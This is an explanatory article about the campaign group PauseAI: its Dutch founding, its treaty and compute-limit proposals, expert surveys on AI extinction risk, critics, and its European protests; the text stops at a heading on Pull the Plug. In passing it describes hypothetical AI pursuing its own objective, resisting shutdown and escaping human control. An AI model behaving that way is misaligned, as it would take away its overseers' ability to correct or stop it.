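# PauseAI: its Dutch origins, its European protests and its case that AI extinction risk concerns every country

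## How PauseAI began in Utrecht and what it demands

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to stop companies from training more powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers can show that such systems are safe and until the systems are under democratic control. The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started it in Utrecht in the spring of 2023. Its volunteers hold street protests and write to and meet politicians. By 2026, it had national groups in more than fifteen countries.

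A few terms recur in PauseAI's material. Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk covers any danger that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. The pause, the group's central demand, is a halt to training more powerful general AI, agreed between governments.

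### Meindertsma and the spring of 2023

Meindertsma had a background in databases and web software. He had co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for involving citizens in political decisions, and he ran Ontola, a software firm that aims to give people more control over their data. His interest in AI risk goes back to Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who was then at Oxford. Volpicelli (2023), in the Politico article *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, traced it to a talk by Bostrom, while other accounts name Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and both may be true.

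AI safety stayed theoretical for Meindertsma for about seven years. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he recalled seeing it as an interesting problem that somebody else would have to fix after his lifetime. GPT-3 and GPT-4, language models from the American company OpenAI, changed his mind about the timing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he opened a group on the messaging platform Discord and put his job as Ontola's chief executive on hold. He was 31 when Volpicelli met him, and said his greatest fear was that alignment research was not advancing as fast as AI.

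The launch date is also uncertain. Volpicelli, writing on 24 May 2023, put it a month earlier, in April. PauseAI's *About Us* gives May, the month of its first public action, a protest at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Most likely, the online group came first and PauseAI now dates its launch from that protest.

An open letter inspired PauseAI's name, Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The Future of Life Institute, a US-based non-profit, published the letter in March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others thought the letter exaggerated a science-fiction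 scenario at the expense of present harms, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, wanted the pause to have no end date.

PauseAI adopted the letter's call for a pause and its threshold for which AI systems the pause should cover. But it wanted the pause to last as long as necessary rather than six months, and it directed its demand at governments instead of starting with the laboratories, as the letter had.

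### The demands

PauseAI at first demanded a stop to the roll-out of ever more powerful AI systems and an AI treaty signed by every government, Volpicelli reported in May 2023. Soon after, Meindertsma and Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed a mechanism in a joint article. They wanted governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4. Regulators would judge this by the amount of computation a training run needs, and would adjust the limit as algorithms became more efficient. The United States and the United Kingdom, home to the leading laboratories, could act alone at short notice. A treaty would follow, preferably at the AI safety summit the British government was planning for that autumn.

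PauseAI (2024) worked this up into a full proposal, dated October 2024. All member states of the United Nations would sign a treaty that creates an international AI safety agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body that inspects nuclear sites. A developer would then face these controls in turn:

1. Before training any model above a certain size, the developer needs the agency's approval. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the cut-off.
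2. If the model is a general system more powerful than GPT-4, the agency may approve the training only if its safety can be guaranteed. A model falls under this rule if it has more than 10^12 parameters, or if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if its developers can expect it to outperform GPT-4.
3. Before release, independent testers examine the finished model. The developer may deploy it only if they find no dangerous capabilities.

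Inspectors would look for secret training runs by tracking specialised chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centres and encouraging whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are not a target.

Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that testing before release is not enough, because a dangerous model is a threat even while it sits on a company's server. Hackers can steal it, or it can leak, as Meta's Llama model did. Tests also miss capabilities, and users can add new ones later by connecting a model to other software. He therefore argues that control has to come before training, which he considers feasible because so few companies make the necessary hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips, and it depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet equipment used for the most advanced chips.

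Meindertsma told the podcast that the pause concerns only the largest models, but the plan gives one billion parameters as an example of the cut-off above which a model would need the agency's approval. That is a thousandth of the parameter limit in the second rule, and OpenAI's GPT-2 already exceeded it in 2019. Needing approval is not a ban, but an agency that applied this cut-off would be licensing a great deal of ordinary AI work.

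In October 2024 PauseAI's headline demand was still a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". PauseAI (2025), the February 2025 version, asks instead for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems", probably because GPT-4 was nearly two years old by then and several newer models had overtaken it. The specific limits hardly changed. The figures for parameters and computation are the same, and a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has replaced the comparison with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about that when it came out. Neither version includes the correction for better algorithms that Barten and Meindertsma had wanted, although the capability limit would catch some models that a fixed computation limit misses.

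PauseAI's proposed route to the treaty changed more. By February 2025 governments had held three AI safety summits without producing anything binding, and PauseAI concluded that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too easy to block. It now wants a new process that is fast, involves both the United States and China, wins support from all countries and gives no single country a veto. These conditions are in tension, because if American and Chinese participation is crucial, either government can stop the treaty by staying away. In its press release *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (1 November 2026), PauseAI Deutschland calls on Germany to make the first move by starting negotiations together with the other EU states and partners such as Britain.

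Meindertsma said in 2024 that AI must be "provably safe" before a pause can end, by which he meant a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour, such as pursuing its own objective and resisting being shut down. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, objected that no such proof could cover a tool for finding security holes, since both attackers and defenders can use it, and that even a flashlight is not provably safe. Meindertsma largely conceded the point. He did not know how to build a provably safe system or exactly how to define one, and he admitted that the proposal was "a bit vague" about when to resume. He argued instead that governments can lift a pause at any time, but nobody can undo the creation of a superhuman AI. This is a reason to stop early, but it provides no test for when to start again. Both versions of PauseAI's proposal accept that alignment may turn out to be unsolvable,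 in which case PauseAI would never allow the training. The pause described as "temporary" in the 2025 headline could therefore become permanent. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organisation PauseAI US, wrote that PauseAI has asked from the beginning for an "indefinite" pause, until it is safe to resume.

Some of the plan's later measures would affect far more than large companies. PauseAI expects training to become so cheap that a superintelligence might one day need only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, perhaps on consumer hardware. For that scenario, it suggests limiting advances in chips and restricting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, using methods similar to those states use against illegal pornography. In the shorter term, it would ban training on copyrighted material and make developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems.

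Meindertsma has argued that governments can agree on such things, citing the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. The laser ban is the closer match in one respect, because states adopted it before armies widely used the weapons. But neither treaty required governments to give up a technology from which they expected large economic gains, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals. PauseAI's leaders made a similar point in 2026 about the international moratorium on human cloning. They argued that governments reached it without much public pressure, but that the incentives to continue with AI are so strong that only an organised public can overcome them.

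### The organisation and its money

In May 2023 PauseAI was a Discord server with about 140 members. Meindertsma told Volpicelli that most of them worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. Eleven months later he put the number at about 800. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, Stichting PauseAI dates from 13 February 2024 and has had Dutch charity status since the same day, which gives donors tax advantages. A *stichting* is a foundation, which under Dutch law has a board but no members. Stichting PauseAI is PauseAI Global, which coordinates the national groups.

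Its board has three unpaid members: Meindertsma as chair, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer, and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory as secretary. The two Dutch organisations have been linked since PauseAI began, as Ruben Dieleman, who worked for the Observatory, was among the handful of people at the first Brussels protest. They differ on when to halt potentially unsafe AI training. PauseAI wants it halted now, while the Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes an agreement under which the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt it once AI comes too close to escaping human control.

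Meindertsma led the international organisation until a reorganisation that began in December 2025. Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years and then built up the French group, is now chief executive. A small paid team replaced a leadership group of around twenty people. National groups run their own campaigns but agree to common documents, and PauseAI Global can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI lists chapter leads from Spain, Sweden, Czechia, Romania, Serbia, Nigeria, Kenya, Canada and Australia, among others, but none for the Netherlands. The French group has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff, and PauseAI Deutschland has 15 local groups.

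PauseAI US is separate from this structure and has its own staff and budget. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, leads it from Berkeley. Elmore expelled two activists who wanted to break the law in their protests, and they founded a rival group, Stop AI, in 2024. The separation between PauseAI and PauseAI US mattered in April 2026, after a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server, Goldman reports. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore stressed that the server belonged to the global organisation and was separate from PauseAI US's channels.

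PauseAI's leaders put the international organisation's budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at less than $600,000, and warned that its money would last only until October 2026. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. PauseAI US, by comparison, budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries alone. PauseAI's largest donor is the Future of Life Institute, the American publisher of the 2023 letter. The institute also funds PauseAI US, though Elmore describes the institute and PauseAI as otherwise completely independent.

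### Which parts are Dutch, British and American

The founder, the city, the foundation and its whole board are Dutch, as is the Observatory that supplied an early ally and a board member. PauseAI's ideas owe most to Oxford, where Bostrom and Toby Ord worked. Following Ord's book *The Precipice*, Barten and Meindertsma rank AI above climate change, pandemics and nuclear war as a cause of extinction. Britain also hosted the first summit where they hoped to see a treaty.

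PauseAI's origins give some support to the view that fear of AI extinction is an American import. The word "pause", the GPT-4 yardstick and the chatbot that prompted Meindertsma to act all came from the United States. The Future of Life Institute is only partly American, since its founders include the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn and the Swedish-American physicist Max Tegmark. The institute's money matters a good deal to PauseAI now, but it does not explain the founding. In May 2023 PauseAI told Volpicelli that it had no sponsors or interest groups behind it.

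## The argument that the risk is universal, and the experts and surveys behind it

PauseAI wants help from governments that have no leading AI company to regulate, the Dutch one among them. It argues that they should care because AI could kill their citizens as easily as anyone else's. Step by step, the argument is:

1. AI systems are gaining abilities faster than researchers are learning to align them.
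2. If that continues, some company will build a superintelligence that nobody can control, and it could kill everyone.
3. Such a system would not stop at borders, so people in countries that had no part in building it would die as well.
4. Companies and states that are racing each other cannot stop alone.
5. Every government therefore has a stake in a pause, and only a treaty can bring one about.

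The claims about alignment, loss of control and borders are claims of fact about machines that nobody has built yet. The claim about racing is a claim of fact about how companies and governments behave under competition, and the conclusion is a political judgement.

If an AI system killed all humans, people in the Netherlands and every other country would die, whoever had built it. So the risk is universal if it is real, and most of the dispute is about whether it is real. Countries do differ in how much their people gain from AI and how much say they have over its development. This arguably makes PauseAI's case stronger in Europe, where people would face the danger without being able to vote out the governments that permit it.

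The argument that a shared danger calls for a treaty is harder to defend. The danger gives every government a reason to act, but it doesn't show which action would work. Barten and Meindertsma themselves thought in 2023 that the United States and Britain could start without other countries.

### The Brussels press release

PauseAI (2023) made most of this argument in the press release for its Brussels protest of 23 May 2023. To show how fast AI was advancing, it cited a 2020 estimate that AI would pass university entrance exams by 2050. GPT-4 passed them in March 2023. PauseAI said that AI companies were caught in a race that put safety second, and concluded that they would not stop voluntarily. It argued that a single country would also find it difficult to pause, because countries have reasons not to go first, and therefore called for an international summit.

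Five weeks later, PauseAI urged Britain to pause first after all, quoting protesters who thought a national pause would make a global one "far more likely". The two positions are compatible if one government is willing to lead, but in that case a pause could begin without a treaty.

PauseAI relied on experts to argue that the danger is real. In its Brussels release, it wrote that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI will end humanity. It then asked whether readers would board a plane if half of the aircraft engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

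The figure goes back to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. Two of the results resemble PauseAI's sentence.

One survey question asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, but 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, close to PauseAI's figure of half, and 25% gave it zero.

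The other comes from a question that AI Impacts put to a random subset of respondents about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only 162 people answered this version, and their median answer was 10%.

PauseAI overstated the result in either case, because both questions also cover outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future.

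The 10% is also higher than the 5% median among another 149 people, who answered a broader question about AI advances causing the same outcome in any way. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts suggested that the difference was either noise or a known bias that makes people find a specific story more probable than a general one.

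Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also spread the claim, and Sundin criticised them for it in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. The small number of answers is a weaker objection than it looks, because few people chose not to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team assigns many questions at random to keep the survey short, and that people rarely skip the ones they see. A random 162 out of 738 is a fair sample of the people who replied, with a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points for a share near half. But random assignment doesn't correct for any difference between the people who replied and the 83% who didn't.

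### The same questions in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with researchers from six publication venues instead of two. They received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they reached, and the medians were the same as in the earlier survey.

| Outcome | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Mean in 2023 |
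|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run result of high-level machine intelligence | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about control again had twice the median of the broader one, this time with far more answers, so the difference is probably not noise. Across the four wordings, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. PauseAI's "half" is at the top of that range. On the question about long-run results, the share had fallen from 48% to 38%.

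Wording can matter much more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for both Europe and North America, which does not fit the idea that the worry is American. On the long-run question, however, the Asian and North American medians were both 5%, and the categories show where people studied, not where they live now. Grace adds in the FAQ that researchers who studied in Asia were less likely to respond, so a more representative sample would probably have been slightly more worried.

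People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave higher estimates, with a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the risk may make people take it more seriously, or worried people may think about it more. Grace uses the lower figure to answer a common suspicion that worried researchers inflated the survey's result by replying in greater numbers. If they had, the median should drop when she leaves them out, but it stays at 5%.

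Other answers give some support to PauseAI's claim that alignment is lagging. Of respondents, 57% considered the alignment problem harder than other problems in AI, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. But many researchers apparently see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still want AI development to continue. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

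### Surveys since then

Both surveys are now dated. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025, but it reports the same answers, with more checks on who took part. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by then.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because this treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

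The 3% is a share of people, whereas AI Impacts' 5% is a probability, so the two do not contradict each other. Someone may worry most about propaganda and still give extinction a 10% chance. The study by O'Donovan and colleagues is dated March 2026, but respondents answered in the summer of 2024. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses analysed come to about 4% of the researchers invited.

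The newest evidence is more favourable to PauseAI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This result bears on PauseAI's demand as well as on the danger. If the two samples are comparable, opinion has shifted a long way since 2023, when 35% preferred slower progress, but much of the gap could come from asking a different group a different question.

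Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard was asked a slightly adapted version of AI Impacts' broad question. The median answer before the event began was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, but people who attend an event about AI risk are not a random sample. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus, by contrast, put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about three points of that to AI.

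### Where the plane comparison fails

The comparison is right that passengers would refuse to board at a 5% or even 1% risk, without waiting for engineers to agree. Correcting PauseAI's 10% to 5% therefore only slightly weakens its argument.

AI researchers are guessing when they give these percentages. An engineer who gives an aircraft a 10% chance of crashing can point to stress tests, inspections and decades of accident records, but no such records exist for superintelligence. Grace and colleagues know of no special forecasting skill among their respondents, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better than humans by 2047, but did not give them an even chance of being able to do every *job* until 2116.

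A cancelled flight is also only a minor inconvenience to the passenger, while a pause would delay any good AI might do in areas such as medicine and education. In another respect the comparison is too mild, because a passenger can choose not to fly but nobody can opt out of human extinction.

Grace claims less for the surveys than PauseAI does. The answers show that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously, contrary to what people used to assume. She thinks the answers are a reason to study the risk urgently and more carefully, but she advises against acting on the exact numbers.

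### What Hinton and Bengio have said and signed

The Brussels release also named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction as 10–20%. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design AI systems without goals of their own. He told Fortune in January 2026 that this work had made him considerably more optimistic about a technical solution. He is also a named participant in the 2023 survey, so the survey and the views of these well-known researchers are not entirely separate evidence.

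Bengio signed the open letter of March 2023, but Hinton, who was still at Google, did not. Both signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, and they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who went on building frontier AI.

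Hinton and Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. This statement comes much closer to PauseAI's position, though it targets superintelligence and sets no limit at the level of GPT-4. Neither man appears to have endorsed PauseAI itself, so the group can fairly cite them on the danger and, since 2025, on a ban, but not as its supporters.

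The warnings have since grown more urgent. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and added that his company has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Campaigners took Hubinger's warning to Downing Street within days (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026). Hubinger's figure has the same weakness as the one from 2022, since it is a personal judgement and not a measurement. His remark about the missing plan is more useful evidence, because he is in a position to know whether Anthropic has one.

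### The critics, and Meindertsma's reply

Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers the risk negligible. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate as less than 0.01% and labels his scenario "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". On this view, engineers will choose not to build something that kills them. Theresa Züger of Humboldt University in Berlin finds no evidence for the extinction scenario. If she means direct evidence, this is hard to dispute, since nobody has observed a superintelligence. But a risk of this kind could not produce such evidence until it was too late, so the lack of it is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for an ordinary danger.

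Others distrust the surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard are more likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because of how its questions were framed.

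Meindertsma replies to such critics that disagreement among experts is a reason to pause. PauseAI has been open about this disagreement. A month after the Brussels release, it wrote that estimates by AI safety researchers ranged from 2% to 98%. Meindertsma's argument has some force. Suppose that half of the experts put the risk at zero and the other half at 10%. Someone who cannot tell which half to trust should treat the risk as about 5%, which is high when everyone could die.

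It proves less than PauseAI needs. Researchers disagree about the remedy as well as the danger, as the split over faster and slower progress showed. And if disagreement justifies the pause, the pause has to last as long as the disagreement, which may be forever. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Some of the disagreement might therefore shrink as people learn more, although, as in AI Impacts' survey, the others may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

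### Is it a Silicon Valley story?

European critics tend to object less to the estimated probability of extinction than to the attention the risk gets. In *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*, Vanham and Gordon (2023) asked Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, about Sam Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei replied that such risks "are there", but that he did not appreciate the debate if it distracted from problems consumers face today, including mass surveillance, predictive policing and discrimination in hiring.

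O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London blame a few powerful voices in technology and science for a debate that dwells on extremes, and they advise scepticism towards people with a financial stake. It is reasonable to suspect commercial motives. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing because it came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The suspicion applies more to company executives than to Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, or to PauseAI, which wants to stop the companies' main business.

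Researchers seem to worry about other AI risks as well as extinction. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality. The extinction estimates came from the same pool of respondents. Politicians have limited time, though, so Benifei's worry about a crowded agenda could still be justified.

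Where an idea comes from does not determine whether it is true. In 1974, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that industrial chemicals would destroy the ozone layer, a danger that extended beyond California. The first warnings about a technology are also likely to come from the places that build it, whether or not the warnings are right.

If many people hold a view because they read the same books and depend on the same funders, their agreement counts for less than if they had reached it separately. Concern about AI extinction has some of this problem. AI Impacts is based in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a Californian foundation that also funds work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. But the respondents came from around the world, and those who had studied in Asia gave the highest estimates of extinction risk. O'Donovan and colleagues, who have little sympathy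 for extinction talk, found that researchers in Britain did not differ substantially from the rest on any major issue.

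## The protests in The Hague, Brussels, London, Berlin and Amsterdam

PauseAI takes its case to the public mainly through street protests outside company offices, parliaments and summits. The early protests were very small. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, recalled that only two people came to the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Volpicelli counted five protesters in Brussels that May. On 21 November 2026, about 1,000 people marched through London from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, the prime minister's residence.

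The figure of 1,000 is less certain than the others. It appears in *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (2026), from the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, and in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), from a trade news site. Mills adds that PauseAI called the rally its largest so far. Neither Ciudad CCS nor Mills says who counted the crowd.

The table lists the main European protests. Pull the Plug, which supplied one of the counts, is a British group that campaigns mostly against the harms AI does now.

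| Date | Place and target | Demand | Attendance | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2023 | London: Google DeepMind, later the British government | A pause, from late June with Britain going first | 2 at the first protest | Miller, from memory |
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels: Microsoft's lobbying office | Stop the roll-out of more powerful AI; a treaty | 5 | Volpicelli |
| 11 August 2023 | The Hague: Dutch government | Dutch government action on AI risk | – | – |
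| 21 October 2023 | The Hague, London and five places elsewhere | A pause | – | – |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park: first AI safety summit | A pause | About 20 | Forum commenter |
| 13 May 2024 | Berlin, London and other cities, before the Seoul summit | A pause by treaty | About 20 in London | Press |
| February 2025 | Paris, London, Stockholm: Paris AI summit | Make safety the summit's focus | – | – |
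| June 2025 | London: Google DeepMind | Keep its safety commitments | A few dozen, or about 75 | Press; forum commenter |
| 13 December 2025 | Amsterdam: Dutch government and ASML | Restrict sales of chip-making machines | About 25 | PauseAI |
| 23 February 2026 | Brussels: European Parliament | A conference, not a street protest | – | – |
| 28 February 2026 | London: OpenAI, Meta, Google | Company heads should back a pause | About 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | Press; Pull the Plug |
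| September 2026 | Berlin | Slow AI development | – | – |
| 15 or 16 September 2026 | London: Downing Street | Stop the next generation of AI | – | – |
| 1 November 2026 | Berlin: German government | Start negotiating a treaty | About 90 | PauseAI Deutschland |
| 21 November 2026 | London: Downing Street | A pause and binding international rules | About 1,000 | Not stated |

In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), Miller writes that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. A commenter on the post disagreed, saying the growth did not look clearly exponential. According to the commenter, turnout was about the same in November 2023 and May 2024 and surprisingly low in February 2025, and half of the 300 marchers in February 2026 had come with Pull the Plug, leaving about 150 who were asking for a pause.

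The November rally is better evidence for Miller. Doubling every seven months from 300 would have produced about 700 marchers by then, and PauseAI UK apparently drew 1,000 without a partner. But the rally followed an autumn of alarming news about AI, which may explain the jump better than a steady trend does.

### How a protest is meant to work

A protest by five people is not news on its own, so PauseAI tends to choose days when journalists and politicians are already dealing with AI. Its Brussels protest coincided with a Microsoft event on AI, in a week when Google's chief executive was in the city and OpenAI's was touring Europe. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* (2023) announced demonstrations in seven places in six countries for 21 October, eleven days before the Bletchley summit. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety 6* (2023) then invited people to Bletchley Park for the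 summit's opening day. PauseAI also organised protests around the summits in Seoul and Paris.

PauseAI Deutschland held a rally on 1 November 2026, the day before a two-day digital summit held by the German government. Its press release provided a head count, quotations from the speeches and free photographs, enough for a reporter to write the story without attending. It also offered journalists six people to interview during the summit.

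PauseAI UK also uses conferences to recruit people for its marches, because people sign up for a talk more readily than for a protest, and the organisers can then invite them to the protest too. The volunteers' conference in Brussels in February 2026, which ended with a public day in the European Parliament, came five days before the London march.

PauseAI keeps its protests legal. Organisers of a march in London must normally give the police six days' notice, and Dutch and German organisers also notify the authorities, but none needs permission to assemble. Miller describes PauseAI UK's commitment to non-violence as absolute. He wants a measured tone, positive images and no party politics, partly because many members have never campaigned before. He sees their inexperience as an advantage because it makes the group more appealing to people who would not normally join a demonstration.

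Organisers can enforce non-violence among people who march with them, but they have much less control over who joins an open chat server. The suspect in the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home had posted on PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack.

### The Hague and Amsterdam

At PauseAI's first protest in The Hague, on 11 August 2023, protesters gave speeches, handed out flyers and addressed demands to the Dutch government. The timing was awkward because the cabinet had collapsed in July over asylum policy and was only a caretaker, and the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, was in summer recess. The second protest there, in October, was better timed, a month before a general election and shortly before the Bletchley summit.

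The Netherlands had a caretaker government and no leading AI laboratory, so its government could do little beyond supporting a treaty. By December 2025, PauseAI was making a more specific request. According to PauseAI (2025), about 25 people at the Amsterdam protest asked the government and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, to stop supplying companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

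The demand had become much stronger, but the crowd was still small. Miller attributes London's larger turnouts to the presence of Google DeepMind's headquarters, big offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and hundreds of AI safety researchers. If extinction would kill the Dutch as surely as the British, the danger cannot explain why so many more people protest in London. Concern seems to gather where the industry and its critics are, which may explain the small crowd and gives some support to those who see the concern as imported.

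### London, 28 February 2026

The marchers gathered outside OpenAI's office near King's Cross and walked past Meta and Google DeepMind to Google's main London office, stopping for speeches. Afterwards, they ate in a church hall and discussed their fears about AI in small groups. PauseAI wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would in principle, so the demand mainly targeted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The marchers also wanted the British government, whose promises on AI safety had led to no new law, to do more to protect people.

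The most likely number of marchers is about 300. PauseAI's press release (2026) put attendance at more than 300. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* (2026), by an AI news site's reporter who attended, gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500, which includes people at the assembly afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), by a media volunteer for the climate group, claims "thousands", which no other account supports. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, saw only 100 people at the opening rally, but more may have joined later.

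The speakers had very different worries. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, said that people concerned about safety, labour, art and democracy had all concluded that AI should slow down. PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, warned of autonomous weapons and cited the history of nuclear arms as evidence that states can cooperate. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Another speaker objected to the fossil fuels and nuclear power that data centres would need.

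PauseAI's release had a narrower focus and again overstated expert opinion. It quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50% if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. In the AI Impacts surveys, at most about half of respondents had given odds that high, and the question covered more outcomes than extinction.

People along the route were mostly curious. Diners in a burger restaurant stopped eating to stare, Transformer reports. A lawyer who came across the march walked alongside the Extinction Rebellion volunteer and asked what the demands were. He admitted he was worried about his job, because AI sometimes drafted documents better than he did. The volunteer told him first about the energy and water that data centres use, because the darker dangers were harder to explain to a stranger. The march also held up traffic.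 Evans describes three stationary lanes and an ambulance stuck for a few minutes with its siren on.

Miller lists coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, *The Independent* and *The Wall Street Journal*, among others. In *The Spectator*, Evans mocked the chants and compared the fears to those of the 1970s, when experts expected the silicon chip to abolish most work by 1999. According to a full-time PauseAI volunteer, the march competed for attention with war in Iran and the American government's dispute with Anthropic.

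### The coalition with Pull the Plug

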